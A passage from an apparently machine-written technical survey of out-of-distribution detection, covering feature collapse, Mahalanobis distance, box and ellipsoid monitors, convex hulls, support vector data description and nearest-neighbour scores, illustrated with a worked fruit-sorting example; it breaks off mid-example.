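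Discarding a principal component can hide a novel input, as the fruit example shows. The main component of the fruits is the difference between width and height, which accounts for 70% of the variation, and the other is overall size. Suppose a small pineapple comes down the belt at (7, 9). It is 7.2 from the centre of the fruits, so the circle of radius 2.3 easily excludes it. But its height exceeds its width by 2, exactly as for the training pear at (1, 3), so a builder who keeps only the main component can't distinguish the two. Principal components are ranked by how much the familiar inputs vary along them, and a novel input may differ along one that was discarded.

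### Feature collapse

The fruit sorter has the same problem, even though its builder did nothing to cause it. Its only activation, height minus width, is 2 for both the pineapple and the pear at (1, 3). Researchers call this feature collapse when it happens in a trained network. The classifier maps different inputs to the same or nearly the same activations because its training didn't require it to separate them.

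Li and colleagues trained a network on three of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The classes were airplanes, cats and trucks, and the network labelled about 95% of test images correctly. When they then gave it pictures of dogs, the activations almost completely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. The network had learned to tell animals from vehicles, but nothing in its training required it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

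Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) found another form of collapse in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*: inputs that resemble none of the training classes tend to bunch around a single point. In a network trained on faces, for example, ordinary photographs of other things gathered there. This happens because the activations of all inputs start close together before training, and each training step pushes those of the training examples away from this starting point. The activations of other inputs move only to the extent that adjusting the network for the training examples also changes them, so inputs very unlike the training data barely move.

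Huang and colleagues used this to build a detector that flags inputs *close* to the starting point, which they located by feeding in images of random noise. They reported AUROC gains of about 5 points on two large sets of faces. However, they tuned the detector on 1,000 images from each pairing of a familiar and a novel data set, so some of the gain may depend on knowing what kind of novelty to expect.

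Bunching of this kind can make a bounding volume score the strangest inputs as the most familiar. For example, if three classes have centres at (10, 0), (−5, 8.7) and (−5, −8.7), and the starting point is (0, 0), a single ball around all three classes is centred on the starting point, where the strangest inputs bunch. Measuring the distance to the nearest class centre avoids this problem, but it doesn't help detect the dogs, which overlap with a class.

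### Networks that preserve distance

One way to prevent collapse is to limit how far a network may shrink or stretch distances. If h(x) is the list of activations for an input x, the requirement for any two inputs x and x′ is

K₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ K₂‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them. K₂ is a Lipschitz constant. K₁ must be above 0, and it stops the network from bringing distant inputs together. The pineapple and the pear at (1, 3) are 8.49 apart, so if K₁ were 0.5, their activations would have to be at least 4.24 apart. The fruit sorter puts them at distance 0, which breaks the requirement for every possible K₁.

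Two methods from 2020 aim at this. One, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), by van Amersfoort and colleagues, learns a centre for each class, classifies an input by the nearest centre, and treats an input far from every centre as uncertain. Training penalises the network for responding too strongly or too weakly to changes in the input.

SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), by Liu and colleagues, limits how much each block of the network can change distances. Each block adds a correction to its input, and SNGP keeps the Lipschitz constant of that correction at or below a number c. If c is below 1, a block multiplies any distance by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. The guarantee weakens with depth because the shrinkage compounds. With c = 0.5, ten blocks could in the worst case reduce a distance to 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 of its original length. The output layer approximates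 a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

Both methods change how the network is built and trained, so a builder can't simply add them to a finished model. In 2022, Postels and colleagues compared several networks of this general type and found that they detected novel inputs well. But they also found, more importantly for anyone relying on the closeness assumption, that the networks' uncertainty estimates were a poor match for how often they were wrong as inputs shifted gradually away from the training data.

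Preserving distance can also achieve only so much, because both sides of the requirement start from the distance between raw inputs, which for photographs means pixels. A network that preserves every pixel difference preserves differences in the background and lighting as well as in the animal. It may hold the information that separates dogs from cats without making it easy for a detector to find.

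### How much the activations reveal

Li and colleagues tried to measure these two problems separately by asking how much information about novelty the activations hold and how much of it a detector can use. They used four image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their novel images came from the data sets ImageNet-OOD (objects from outside those classes), Textures, and iNaturalist (plants and animals).

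To measure how well the activations separate familiar from novel images, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled examples of both and tested it on images it hadn't seen. No real detector has such examples, so they use the oracle's AUROC as a stand-in for the best score any detector could reach with those activations. On the harder data sets, even the oracle could not separate the images cleanly. Li and colleagues call the shortfall an irreducible error because it comes from inputs that look the same in the activations.

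They then looked at the errors a detector could in principle avoid. They computed the principal components of the familiar and novel activations combined and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC. Using only these directions improved the Mahalanobis detector by an average of over 10 percentage points. For the two transformer classifiers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. Most directions in the activations were therefore adding noise to the distance.

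A builder can't copy this step, because it uses the novel images to choose the directions. The choice also didn't carry over from one kind of novelty to another. In one of the transformers, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Two existing methods for discounting irrelevant directions use only familiar data, but they improved detection with the transformers little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse.

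Performance improved only slowly with model size. Li and colleagues compared twelve models, and the largest, trained on images from across the internet, still had an irreducible error of more than 5 points on ImageNet-OOD. Broad pretraining can also make a test easier than it looks. When they tested 54 models with a score based on the classifier's confidence, detection improved sharply for some of those pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The ImageNet-OOD images come from this larger collection, so these models had already seen the supposedly novel objects.

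### Dataset identity and novelty

The oracle has a weakness of its own. It learns from one novel data set and takes its test on other images from the same data set, so it might succeed by recognising that data set and not novelty in general. Lee and Kang measured how much this matters. They fitted detectors using novel examples, then tested them either on the same novel data set or on one that the fitting had never included. Their tests covered 11 ImageNet classifiers and 6 network designs trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The average AUROCs were:

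| What the detector fits to novel examples | ImageNet, same novel data set | ImageNet, unseen novel data set | CIFAR-100, same novel data set | CIFAR-100, unseen novel data set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Weights for 13 summary measures | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Weights for all the activations | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

The last row is close to the oracle of Li and colleagues. On ImageNet, about three quarters of the fitted detector's apparent advantage over a detector that fits nothing disappears when it is tested on a novel data set it wasn't fitted to. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector does worse than the one that fits nothing. These results support the finding that useful directions don't transfer, although a modest gain of 2.5 points remains on ImageNet. Part of the gap between ordinary detectors and the oracle therefore comes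 from information that identifies a particular collection of images, which no general-purpose detector could have used.

Lee and Kang traced the effect to whether the detector can tell which familiar class an input is near. A detector that can tell might learn that the novel pictures in one collection tend to fall near the flower classes, which may not be true of any other collection. They gave a detector an input's distances to all the class centres, either labelled by class or sorted from smallest to largest. Sorting kept the same numbers but hid which class each belonged to, and this reduced the false gain. Choosing a single constant on one novel data set caused no such inflation. A builder who has some novel examples can therefore reasonably use them to set one number, but should be wary of using them to choose directions.

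Balachandran found a similar gap between the information in signals and what detectors can use, in networks for documents, text and images. He switched off parts of each network and used the resulting changes in its activations as signals. A classifier with these signals and labelled examples of novelty reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00 across 19 settings and seven data sets, and no detector without such examples matched it. A detector based on the signals did not really improve on the plain Mahalanobis distance between activations.

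He also found that a badly built test can make a space look worse than it is. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far worse than guessing. The "novel" class in that test was memos, but the network's training data included memos, so the detector had correctly scored them as familiar. After he removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the same detector reached 0.911.

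### Splitting the activations

Researchers have recently tried to find better directions without using novel examples, often from the weights of the classifier's last layer. In *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) use those weights to define a subspace of the activation space. They project each input's activations onto this subspace and use the reconstruction error as the novelty score. Their method needs no access to the training data, which is useful when the data are private.

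*CORE* (2026) splits the activations into a part that reflects the classifier's confidence and a residual at right angles to it. The residual has a typical direction for each familiar class, which novel inputs don't follow. Adding the scores from the two parts gave an average AUROC of 0.849 over five combinations of model and data set, and the best result in three of them.

With these methods, it is especially easy to see how novelty differs from error. If the last layer is linear, any part of the activations at right angles to all of its weights has no effect on the output. Two inputs whose activations differ only in that part get the same output, even if one is far outside the bounding volume.

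## Enclosing the data in a box, ball, ellipsoid or convex hull

After choosing the space, a builder chooses the shape of the region. In *Enclosing machine learning*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2008) proposed describing a class by the smallest ball, ellipsoid or box that contains its examples, or by a union of several. The convex hull is a fourth option. Below, n is the number of training points and m is the number of measurements in each.

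### Boxes

A box consists of the minimum and maximum of each measurement over the training data. For the six fruits, both width and height run from 1 to 5, so the box is a square with an area of 16. Fitting takes one pass through the data, in time proportional to n × m, and the detector stores only the 2m limits. A new input is inside the box if every measurement is within its limits.

A box suits measurements that vary independently, each within its own range. It doesn't account for how measurements vary together, so it can't detect hidden extrapolation, as in the wooden beam example.

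Boxes also need more data as the number of measurements grows. With n training points, a familiar input has a 2/(n + 1) chance of setting a new minimum or maximum on a given measurement. With 1,000 training points and 100 independent measurements, the input stays inside the box with probability (999/1001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82, so about 18% of familiar inputs cause false alarms. With 10,000 training points, only about 2% do.

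Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, used boxes to monitor neural networks. Their monitor watches one or more layers near the output, where they expect inputs of the same class to produce similar activations. They fitted it in three steps:

1. They ran the training data through the network and, for each class, collected the activations of the inputs that the network classified correctly.
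2. They divided each class's activations into clusters, adding clusters until another one brought little improvement.
3. They drew the tightest possible box around each cluster.

When the network classifies a new input, the monitor checks only the boxes for the predicted class. It accepts the prediction if the activations fall inside any of them. If it covers several layers, the activations must fall inside a box at every layer.

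If each class in the fruit sorter example has its own box, the pear box covers widths from 1 to 3 and heights from 3 to 5, and the apple box covers widths from 3 to 5 and heights from 1 to 3. Their total area is 8, half that of the single box. The monitor flags the cucumber because the sorter calls it a pear and it lies outside the pear box. But it also flags the ordinary pear at (3.5, 4), because three training pears are too few to show how wide pears can be. The monitor accepts the squat pear because the sorter calls it an apple and it lies inside the apple box.

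Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, each time training a network on some of the classes and testing it on all of them. For the digits, they monitored four layers. On a laptop, clustering the 60,000 training images took 159 seconds, constructing the boxes took about 8 seconds, and checking 10,000 test images took 2 seconds. An earlier monitor based on logical formulas, applied to a single layer, took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to run, and it ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons.

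The traffic signs had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few to establish the boxes' limits, so Henzinger and colleagues used coarser clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%. In a test on digits with five known classes, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed every false alarm. Their scoring counted an alarm as correct whenever the network's answer was wrong, even if the input came from a known class, so the results don't measure novelty detection alone.

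They also tried other shapes. Balls were too coarse because different neurons have different ranges. Octagons, which are boxes with extra diagonal limits for each pair of neurons, took 121 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for boxes. The boxes also caught more and raised fewer false alarms, though the test used four layers for boxes and only one for octagons.

Yahiaoui and colleagues replace the original monitor's yes-or-no output with a score, the number of monitored values that fall outside their limits. If the predicted class has several boxes, the score is the lowest count among them. The cucumber scores 2 against the pear box and the pear at (3.5, 4) scores 1, so a threshold of 1 would accept the pear and still flag the cucumber. The score doesn't measure how far a value is outside its limits.

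Box monitors are attractive for aviation because they are simple and fast. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies one to the internal features of a vision-based landing system. A separate check in that system is also a box, with four dimensions, because it compares four properties of each image, including brightness and amount of edges, with ranges learned from the training images.

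### Balls

The centre of the smallest enclosing ball is the point that minimises the distance to the farthest training point, and that distance is the radius. Finding the ball is a standard optimisation problem that gives each training point a weight. The centre is the weighted average of the points, and only points on the surface have weights above 0. Testing an input takes one distance calculation, and the detector stores m + 1 numbers, which are the m coordinates of the centre and the radius.

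In the fruit example, the pear at (2, 5) and the apple at (4, 1) determine the ball. Its centre is halfway between them, at (3, 3), and its radius is 2.24. The builder drew almost the same circle earlier, around the average fruit.

A single bad measurement can greatly change the smallest enclosing circle. Suppose the machine records the pear at (2, 5) as (2, 10). The circle then has its centre at (3, 5.5) and a radius of 4.61, and its area grows from 15.7 to 66.8. The cucumber at (0, 7) is 3.35 from the new centre, so the detector accepts it. The same mistake stretches the box upwards but not sideways, so the box still excludes the cucumber, which is too narrow.

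More data would not reduce the bad point's effect on the smallest circle. With 6,000 fruits in the original circle instead of six, the bad point would move their average height by less than 0.001 but would still move the centre of the smallest circle by 2.5. A ball therefore suits clean data that spread about equally in every direction. A soft version leaves some points outside, and a kernel version has a boundary that can bend.

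### Ellipsoids

An ellipsoid is a ball stretched by different amounts in different directions, which don't have to line up with the measurements. Dolia, Harris and colleagues (2005), in *Kernel Ellipsoidal Trimming*, describe the minimum-volume ellipsoid by a centre c and a matrix M. These minimise the determinant of M, which is proportional to the square of the volume, while every training point x satisfies

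(x − c)ᵀM⁻¹(x − c) ≤ m.

The fitting procedure starts by giving each of the n points a weight of 1/n. It then calculates c and M as the weighted mean and covariance of the points, evaluates the left-hand side of the formula for each point, and multiplies the point's weight by that value divided by m. Repeating these steps shifts weight to the outermost points. For the fruits, the first round raises the weight of the apple at (5, 3) from 0.167 to 0.238 and lowers that of the pear at (3, 4) to 0.060. The weights settle at 0.25 for each of the four outer fruits and 0 for the two inner ones. The resulting ellipse has an area of 12.6.

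This ellipsoid depends only on the outermost points, so it is as vulnerable to outliers as the ball. Dolia and colleagues fitted an ellipse to simulated data with four outliers, deleted the points on its boundary and fitted it again. The second ellipse excluded all four outliers. In another simulation, they mixed 10 outliers with 100 ordinary points and let the fitting procedure exclude a preset share of the points. This excluded the outliers, but the ellipse was still off-centre.

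The Mahalanobis version skips the optimisation and uses the mean μ and covariance Σ of the training data. Its score is the squared Mahalanobis distance, (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), and a threshold on that score again gives an ellipsoid. Leverage, which identified the unusual wooden beam, is the same score rescaled, plus a constant. The mean and covariance are averages over all the training points, so one bad point has less influence as the data set grows.

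Suppose two measurements each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) are both 2.12 from the centre. The variance is 1.9 along the diagonal where the measurements rise together and 0.1 along the other diagonal, so the squared Mahalanobis distances are 4.5/1.9 ≈ 2.4 for the first point and 4.5/0.1 = 45 for the second. If the data follow a two-dimensional bell curve, 95% of familiar inputs have a squared distance below 5.99, and a detector with that threshold accepts the first point and flags the second. A ball centred on the mean either contains both points or excludes both, and a box reaching two standard deviations each way contains both.

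Storing the ellipsoid takes about m²/2 numbers, and each test takes about that many multiplications, to within a factor of two. For a layer with 1,024 activations, the ellipsoid requires about 526,000 stored numbers, while a box requires 2,048.

The covariance also takes a lot of data to estimate. With 2,000 independent measurements per point and 5,000 training points, the training points lie at a Mahalanobis distance of about 45 from the centre, but new points from the same source lie at about 58. A threshold based on the training distances would therefore flag nearly all the new points as novel. *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc, 2022) simulated this case and found that the detector could recognise novel points only beyond a distance of about 62. With 20,000 training points, the limit fell to about 50.

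If the training data don't vary at all in some direction, the covariance matrix has no inverse. *Igeood* (2022) describes the usual workaround for network activations, which is to use a pseudo-inverse. The pseudo-inverse gives such directions no weight, so the detector misses inputs that are unusual only in those directions.

### Mahalanobis distance on network activations

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) applied the Mahalanobis distance to image classifiers. The method calculates the mean activations of each class and a single covariance matrix of the activations around those means. An input's score is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class mean. The accepted region is a set of ellipsoids of the same size and shape, one around each mean.

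Lee and colleagues' justification starts from softmax, the function classifiers commonly use to turn their final outputs into probabilities. If each class's activations follow a bell curve and all classes share a covariance, the correct formula for the class probabilities is exactly a softmax. But a network can use softmax without bell-shaped activations, and they claimed only that the activations "might" have that shape. As evidence, they showed that assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the network's own output.

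They then tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, using photographs of house numbers as the novel images. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the basic score detected 54.5% of the novel ones, compared with 32.5% for a detector based on the network's confidence. They raised the detection rate to 96.4% by making a small, calculated change to each image and combining scores from several layers, but they had tuned these additions on 1,000 familiar and 1,000 novel images. When they tuned them on deliberately altered familiar images instead, the rate was 75.8%.

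Later work found much less consistent results. Maciejewski and colleagues compared several versions of the distance and found that none was best in every test. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the novel data, the ordinary distance to the nearest class mean had an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.782 for the version with a shared covariance. On a network trained on CIFAR-100, with house numbers as the novel data, the shared-covariance version did better, with 0.818 compared with 0.752 for the ordinary distance.

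Müller and Hein (2025) explained much of this inconsistency in *Mahalanobis++*. They tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five novel data sets, and at a false-alarm rate of 5% the standard detector missed an average of 42.5% of novel images. In many of the networks, the length of the activation vector (its straight-line distance from zero) varied far more than a bell curve with a shared covariance allows. In one network they examined closely, inputs with short activation vectors got low novelty scores, familiar or not. Plain black images often produce small activations, so a detector can accept them even though they look nothing like the training data.

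They fix this by dividing each list by its length before fitting the means and covariance. This cut the average miss rate to 34.9%, the lowest of the methods they compared, although detection got slightly worse on three of the 44 networks. On one network, the standard detector failed 10 of 17 tests with simple synthetic images, and the new version failed none.

The normalised version is now a common starting point, and *MahaVar* (2026) builds on it. But it still misses about one novel image in three, and its performance depends heavily on the network. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found that a classifier's accuracy poorly predicts how well the detector works with it. They divide each activation vector by a power of its length, choosing the power for each network using only familiar data. This usually worked better than leaving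 the length unchanged or removing it completely.

### Convex hulls

The convex hull contains every weighted average of the training points. An input x is therefore inside if there are weights w₁, …, wₙ, none of them negative, such that

w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ = x and w₁ + … + wₙ = 1.

Checking whether such weights exist is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The squat pear at (3.5, 3) is inside because it equals 0.375 × (1, 3) + 0.625 × (5, 3). The cucumber is outside because its width is 0 and every training fruit has a width of at least 1, so no weighted average of those fruits can match it.

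This test avoids building the hull, which is often impossible when the data has many dimensions. For example, a data set might consist of the 40 points that lie one unit from the origin in either direction along each of 20 axes. Its hull has 2²⁰ faces, more than a million, but the membership test has only 40 unknown weights and 21 equations.

Balestriero, Wang and Baraniuk (2022), in *DeepHull*, found that building the exact hull of 100,000 points became impractical beyond nine dimensions. They trained a neural network to approximate the hull, and the computing time stayed nearly constant as the number of dimensions grew. But the share of the approximate region that lay inside the exact hull fell from 92% in three dimensions to 78% in seven.

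The detector has to keep the training points, or at least the corners of the hull, and solve a new linear program for every input. The convex hull suits data with few dimensions and reliable extreme values, where a mixture of familiar inputs is also likely to be familiar. In many dimensions, familiar inputs that weren't in the training data often fall outside the hull.

### Empty space inside the volume

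Boxes, balls and ellipsoids are all convex, so the hull lies inside any of them that contains the same points. The fruits show how much the shapes differ:

| Shape | Numbers stored | Work to test one input | Area around the six fruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 2m | up to 2m comparisons | 16 |
| Ball | m + 1 | about m multiplications | 15.7 |
| Ellipsoid | m(m + 3)/2 | about m² multiplications | 12.6 |
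| Convex hull | up to n × m | a linear program with up to n unknowns | 8 |

Even the convex hull can be mostly empty. Suppose the training points form a ring with inner radius 0.9 and outer radius 1. The smallest ball around them is the whole disc, and 81% of its area contains no data. The hull also covers the hole, as does any other convex shape that contains the points.

The problem can be much worse in many dimensions. A ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 has a volume of 1, and its corners are √10/2 ≈ 1.58 from its centre. The ball through those corners has a volume of (π⁵/120) × (√10/2)¹⁰ ≈ 249, so if the data fill the cube, more than 99.5% of the ball is empty. In two dimensions, the circle around a square has only 1.57 times the square's area. A box can fit just as badly, since the smallest cube around a ten-dimensional ball has about 402 times the ball's volume.

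Splitting the data into clusters can remove some of the empty space, depending on where the splits fall. Cutting the ring into quarters where it crosses the horizontal and vertical axes gives four boxes that together fill the square around the ring. Cutting a thin ring on the diagonals instead gives boxes that cover only about 41% of the square and leave the centre outside. Yahiaoui and colleagues choose a clustering method that discourages long, thin clusters, because compact clusters give tighter boxes.

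Enclosing empty space can sometimes help. In Tax's pump experiment, the boundary method did well because it covered the gaps between the training clusters. But a builder can't determine from the training data alone whether a gap contains normal inputs that nobody has sampled or inputs that the detector should flag.

Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a point inside a box may not belong to the same class as the training points there. They suggest running a second novelty detector alongside the boxes to catch novel inputs that fall inside them.

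If a model gives a wrong answer in the middle of the ring, the closeness assumption still holds, because the input was far from all the training data. The volume was too loose, and a tighter shape would have excluded the input. But a model can also be wrong about an input 0.01 from a training point on the ring. Tightening the shape would not help in that case, because any region with enough room for ordinary variation would include the input. A builder can tell the two cases apart by measuring how far the input is from its nearest training points.

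## Fitting boundaries that follow the shape of the data

Boxes, balls, ellipsoids and hulls are convex, so they cover the hole in a ring of data. The tightest ones also depend on a few extreme points. *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors* (Tax and Duin, 1999) introduced support vector data description (SVDD), which addresses both problems. SVDD fits a ball that may leave some training points outside, and it can do so in a transformed space, where a round boundary corresponds to a curved one around the original data.

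### A ball that leaves some points out

Let a be the centre of the ball and R its radius. Each training point xᵢ also has a slack ξᵢ, the amount by which its squared distance from the centre exceeds R², or 0 if the point is inside. SVDD minimises

R² + C(ξ₁ + … + ξₙ), subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The builder chooses C, which is the price of leaving points outside.

The usual way to solve this problem is to attach a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 to each distance constraint and a multiplier γᵢ ≥ 0 to each condition ξᵢ ≥ 0. This gives

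L = R² + C Σξᵢ − Σαᵢ(R² + ξᵢ − ‖xᵢ − a‖²) − Σγᵢξᵢ.

At the solution, the derivatives of L are 0, which gives three conditions:

- From R²: α₁ + … + αₙ = 1.
- From a: a = α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ.
- From ξᵢ: αᵢ = C − γᵢ, so αᵢ lies between 0 and C.

The multipliers αᵢ are therefore weights, and the centre is the weighted average of the training points. Substituting these conditions into L leaves the dual problem, which has only the weights as unknowns: maximise

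Σ αᵢ(xᵢ·xᵢ) − ΣΣ αᵢαⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ).

Here x·y is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching measurements. Points with weights above 0 are called support vectors. A point's weight shows where it lies:

| Weight | Position of the training point |
|---|---|
| 0 | Inside the ball or on its surface |
| Between 0 and C | On the surface |
| C | Outside the ball or on its surface |

The radius is the distance from the centre to any point whose weight is strictly between 0 and C. Sometimes no such point exists. With C = 0.5, for example, the training fruits at (2, 5) and (4, 1) have weights of 0.5 and the other four have weights of 0. Every radius from 2 to 2.24 then gives the same objective value, because any reduction in R² adds an equal amount to the slack penalty. Chang, Lee and Lin, in *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description*, prove that the best squared radius can be anywhere in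 an interval in such cases, and they use the midpoint.

Suppose the machine again records the pear at (2, 5) as (2, 10). The smallest circle around all six points has its centre at (3, 5.5) and a squared radius of 21.25. With C = 0.3, SVDD gives weights of 0.3 to the bad pear and the apple at (4, 1), and 0.2 to the fruits at (1, 3) and (5, 3). The centre moves to (3, 4.5) and the radius falls from 4.61 to 2.5. The SVDD objective is 6.25 + 0.3 × (25 + 7) = 15.85, compared with 21.25 for the full circle. The cucumber at (0, 7) is 3.91 from the new centre, so the detector flags it.

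But the new circle also leaves out the apple at (4, 1), which is a real measurement. Tax and Duin warn that a low C can remove valuable examples in this way. The bad pear still has 30% of the weight and pulls the centre upwards. Its influence shrinks with more data, because C can be smaller. With 1,000 fruits and C = 0.01, a single bad pear has at most 1% of the weight.

The weights also limit how many points can lie outside. A point outside has ξᵢ > 0, which requires γᵢ = 0 and therefore αᵢ = C. If k points are outside, their weights add up to kC, which can't exceed 1, so k ≤ 1/C. The same limit follows from the objective being minimized. Raising R² by a small amount δ adds δ to the objective but subtracts Cδ for each point outside, so a larger ball lowers the objective whenever more than 1/C points are outside. In the example, 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3, so at most three points could be outside, and two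 were.

If C is below 1/n, the dual problem has no solution, because n weights of at most C can't add up to 1. Chang and colleagues point out that the original problem still has one. Even with every point outside, enlarging the ball adds more to the objective than it removes in penalties, so the radius is 0 and the centre is the mean of the data. The detector then flags every input except the mean itself. If C is above 1, the penalty for leaving points outside is large enough that SVDD always returns the smallest ball around all the points. Builders often write C as 1/(νn), which makes ν the largest share of training points that can lie outside.

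### Bending the boundary with a kernel

To test a new input z, the detector computes its squared distance from the centre:

‖z − a‖² = z·z − 2 Σ αᵢ(z·xᵢ) + ΣΣ αᵢαⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ).

Both this formula and the dual problem use the data only through inner products. SVDD can therefore replace each inner product with a kernel K(x, y), a function that equals the inner product of x and y after some transformation. It then fits a ball in the transformed space without computing the transformed points.

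The common choice is the Gaussian kernel, K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/s²). It equals 1 when two inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Since K(z, z) = 1 for every input, the test simplifies to accepting z if

α₁K(z, x₁) + … + αₙK(z, xₙ) ≥ ρ,

where ρ is the value of this sum at the support vectors on the boundary. Each support vector adds a bump centred on itself, and the detector accepts inputs where the bumps add up to enough.

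The width s determines the shape of the boundary. When s is much larger than the distances in the data, K(x, y) is close to 1 − ‖x − y‖²/s², and the problem becomes the ordinary ball problem. When s is very small, the kernel between any two different points is almost 0. All the weights then equal 1/n, and the region breaks up into separate pieces around single training points.

With s = 0.5, even the two closest training fruits, which are √2 apart, have a kernel value of exp(−8) ≈ 0.0003. Each training fruit's sum therefore comes almost entirely from its own bump and is about 1/6 ≈ 0.167, which is also ρ. An ordinary new pear at (3.5, 4) is 0.5 from the nearest training fruit. Its sum is about exp(−1)/6 ≈ 0.061, which is below ρ, so the detector flags it. The islands are so small that almost any new fruit would cause a false alarm.

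A width between these extremes can exclude the hole in a ring. Suppose many training points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. By symmetry, they have equal weights, and the sums are:

| Width s | Sum at the centre of the ring | Sum on the ring (ρ) | Is the centre accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.65 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.31 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.14 | No |

The change happens at a width of about 0.86.

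Tax and Duin choose the width s by counting support vectors. Removing a training point that isn't a support vector leaves the ball unchanged, so the detector would have accepted that point even without training on it, but removing a support vector can shrink the ball and leave the point outside. The share of training points that are support vectors is therefore an estimate of the false-alarm rate. For the six original fruits, it is 2/6 ≈ 33% with the plain ball and 100% with a kernel of width 0.5. If the share is too high, the builder increases s.

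This count doesn't measure misses, which depend on the novel inputs. *Peak Criterion for Kernel Bandwidth Selection for Support Vector Data Description* (2016) describes how a large kernel width gives a round boundary that underfits, while a small one gives a wiggly boundary that overfits. It proposes an automatic rule for finding a smooth boundary that keeps the main features of the data. If a builder has some novel examples, the method in Tax and Duin's *Support Vector Data Description* (2004) can use them to tighten the boundary.

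### Separating the data from the origin

The one-class support vector machine starts from a different picture. Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, look for a flat boundary in the transformed space, with most of the data on one side and the origin on the other. If Φ(x) is the transformed version of x, the method minimises

½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σξᵢ, subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

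The direction w is again a weighted sum of the training points, Σαᵢ Φ(xᵢ). The dual problem is to minimise ½ ΣΣ αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ), where the weights add up to 1 and each lies between 0 and 1/(νn).

With a Gaussian kernel, the one-class SVM gives the same weights as SVDD if C = 1/(νn). The SVDD dual maximises Σ αᵢK(xᵢ, xᵢ) − ΣΣ αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ). The first term is always 1, because K(xᵢ, xᵢ) = 1 and the weights add up to 1, so SVDD minimises the double sum, as the one-class SVM does. Setting C = 1/(νn) makes the limits on the weights match too. Both detectors then compare Σ αᵢK(z, xᵢ) with its value at the same support vectors, so they have the same boundary.

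There is also a geometric reason the two methods agree. Under a Gaussian kernel, every transformed point has length 1, so the data lie on the surface of a sphere around the origin. A ball that overlaps this surface cuts out a round cap, and so does a flat boundary. Weinstein (2009) notes in *Support Vector Novelty Detection* that the two methods agree for any kernel that depends only on the difference between two inputs.

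With other kernels, they can disagree completely. When fitted to the six fruits using the plain inner product and no slack, the one-class support vector machine draws a line through (1, 3) and (4, 1). It accepts every object for which 2 × width + 3 × height is at least 11. This sum is 21 for the cucumber and 41 for the pineapple at (7, 9), so the detector accepts both. The region it accepts is unbounded and therefore isn't a bounding volume.

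*The Trace Criterion for Kernel Bandwidth Selection for Support Vector Data Description* (2018) points out that support vector data description and one-class SVMs are the same under a Gaussian kernel, so rules for choosing the kernel's width for one also apply to the other. *One-Class SVMs for Document Classification* found that one-class SVMs beat several simpler methods at recognising documents on a topic, but their results depended heavily on the kernel and on how the documents were turned into numbers.

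### Nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour detection requires no optimisation. Its score is the distance from a new input to the closest training point, so with a threshold of τ the accepted region is the union of balls of radius τ around the training points. With τ = 1.5, the fruit detector accepts the new pear at (3.5, 4), which is 0.5 from the closest training point, and flags the cucumber, which is 2.83 from the closest training point. The centre of the ring with inner radius 0.9 is at least 0.9 from every training point, so any threshold below 0.9 excludes it.

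A single bad training point adds only one ball to this region, but the detector accepts anything inside that ball. If the data contain the bad pear at (2, 10), an object at (2, 9.5) scores 0.5. The distance to the k-th nearest neighbour is a safer score, because the detector then accepts an input only if at least k training points are within τ of it. With k = 2, the same object scores 5.59.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied this score to the activations just before a classifier's output. They first divide each activation vector by its length, then measure the straight-line distance to the k-th nearest training vector. The following example shows why the division matters. Suppose the network has two activations and three training images, with activations (9, 12), (16, 12) and (7, 24). Dividing by their lengths of 15, 20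 and 25 gives (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.28, 0.96). A new familiar image has activations (24, 32), and a novel one has (5, 0). With k = 2, the scores are:

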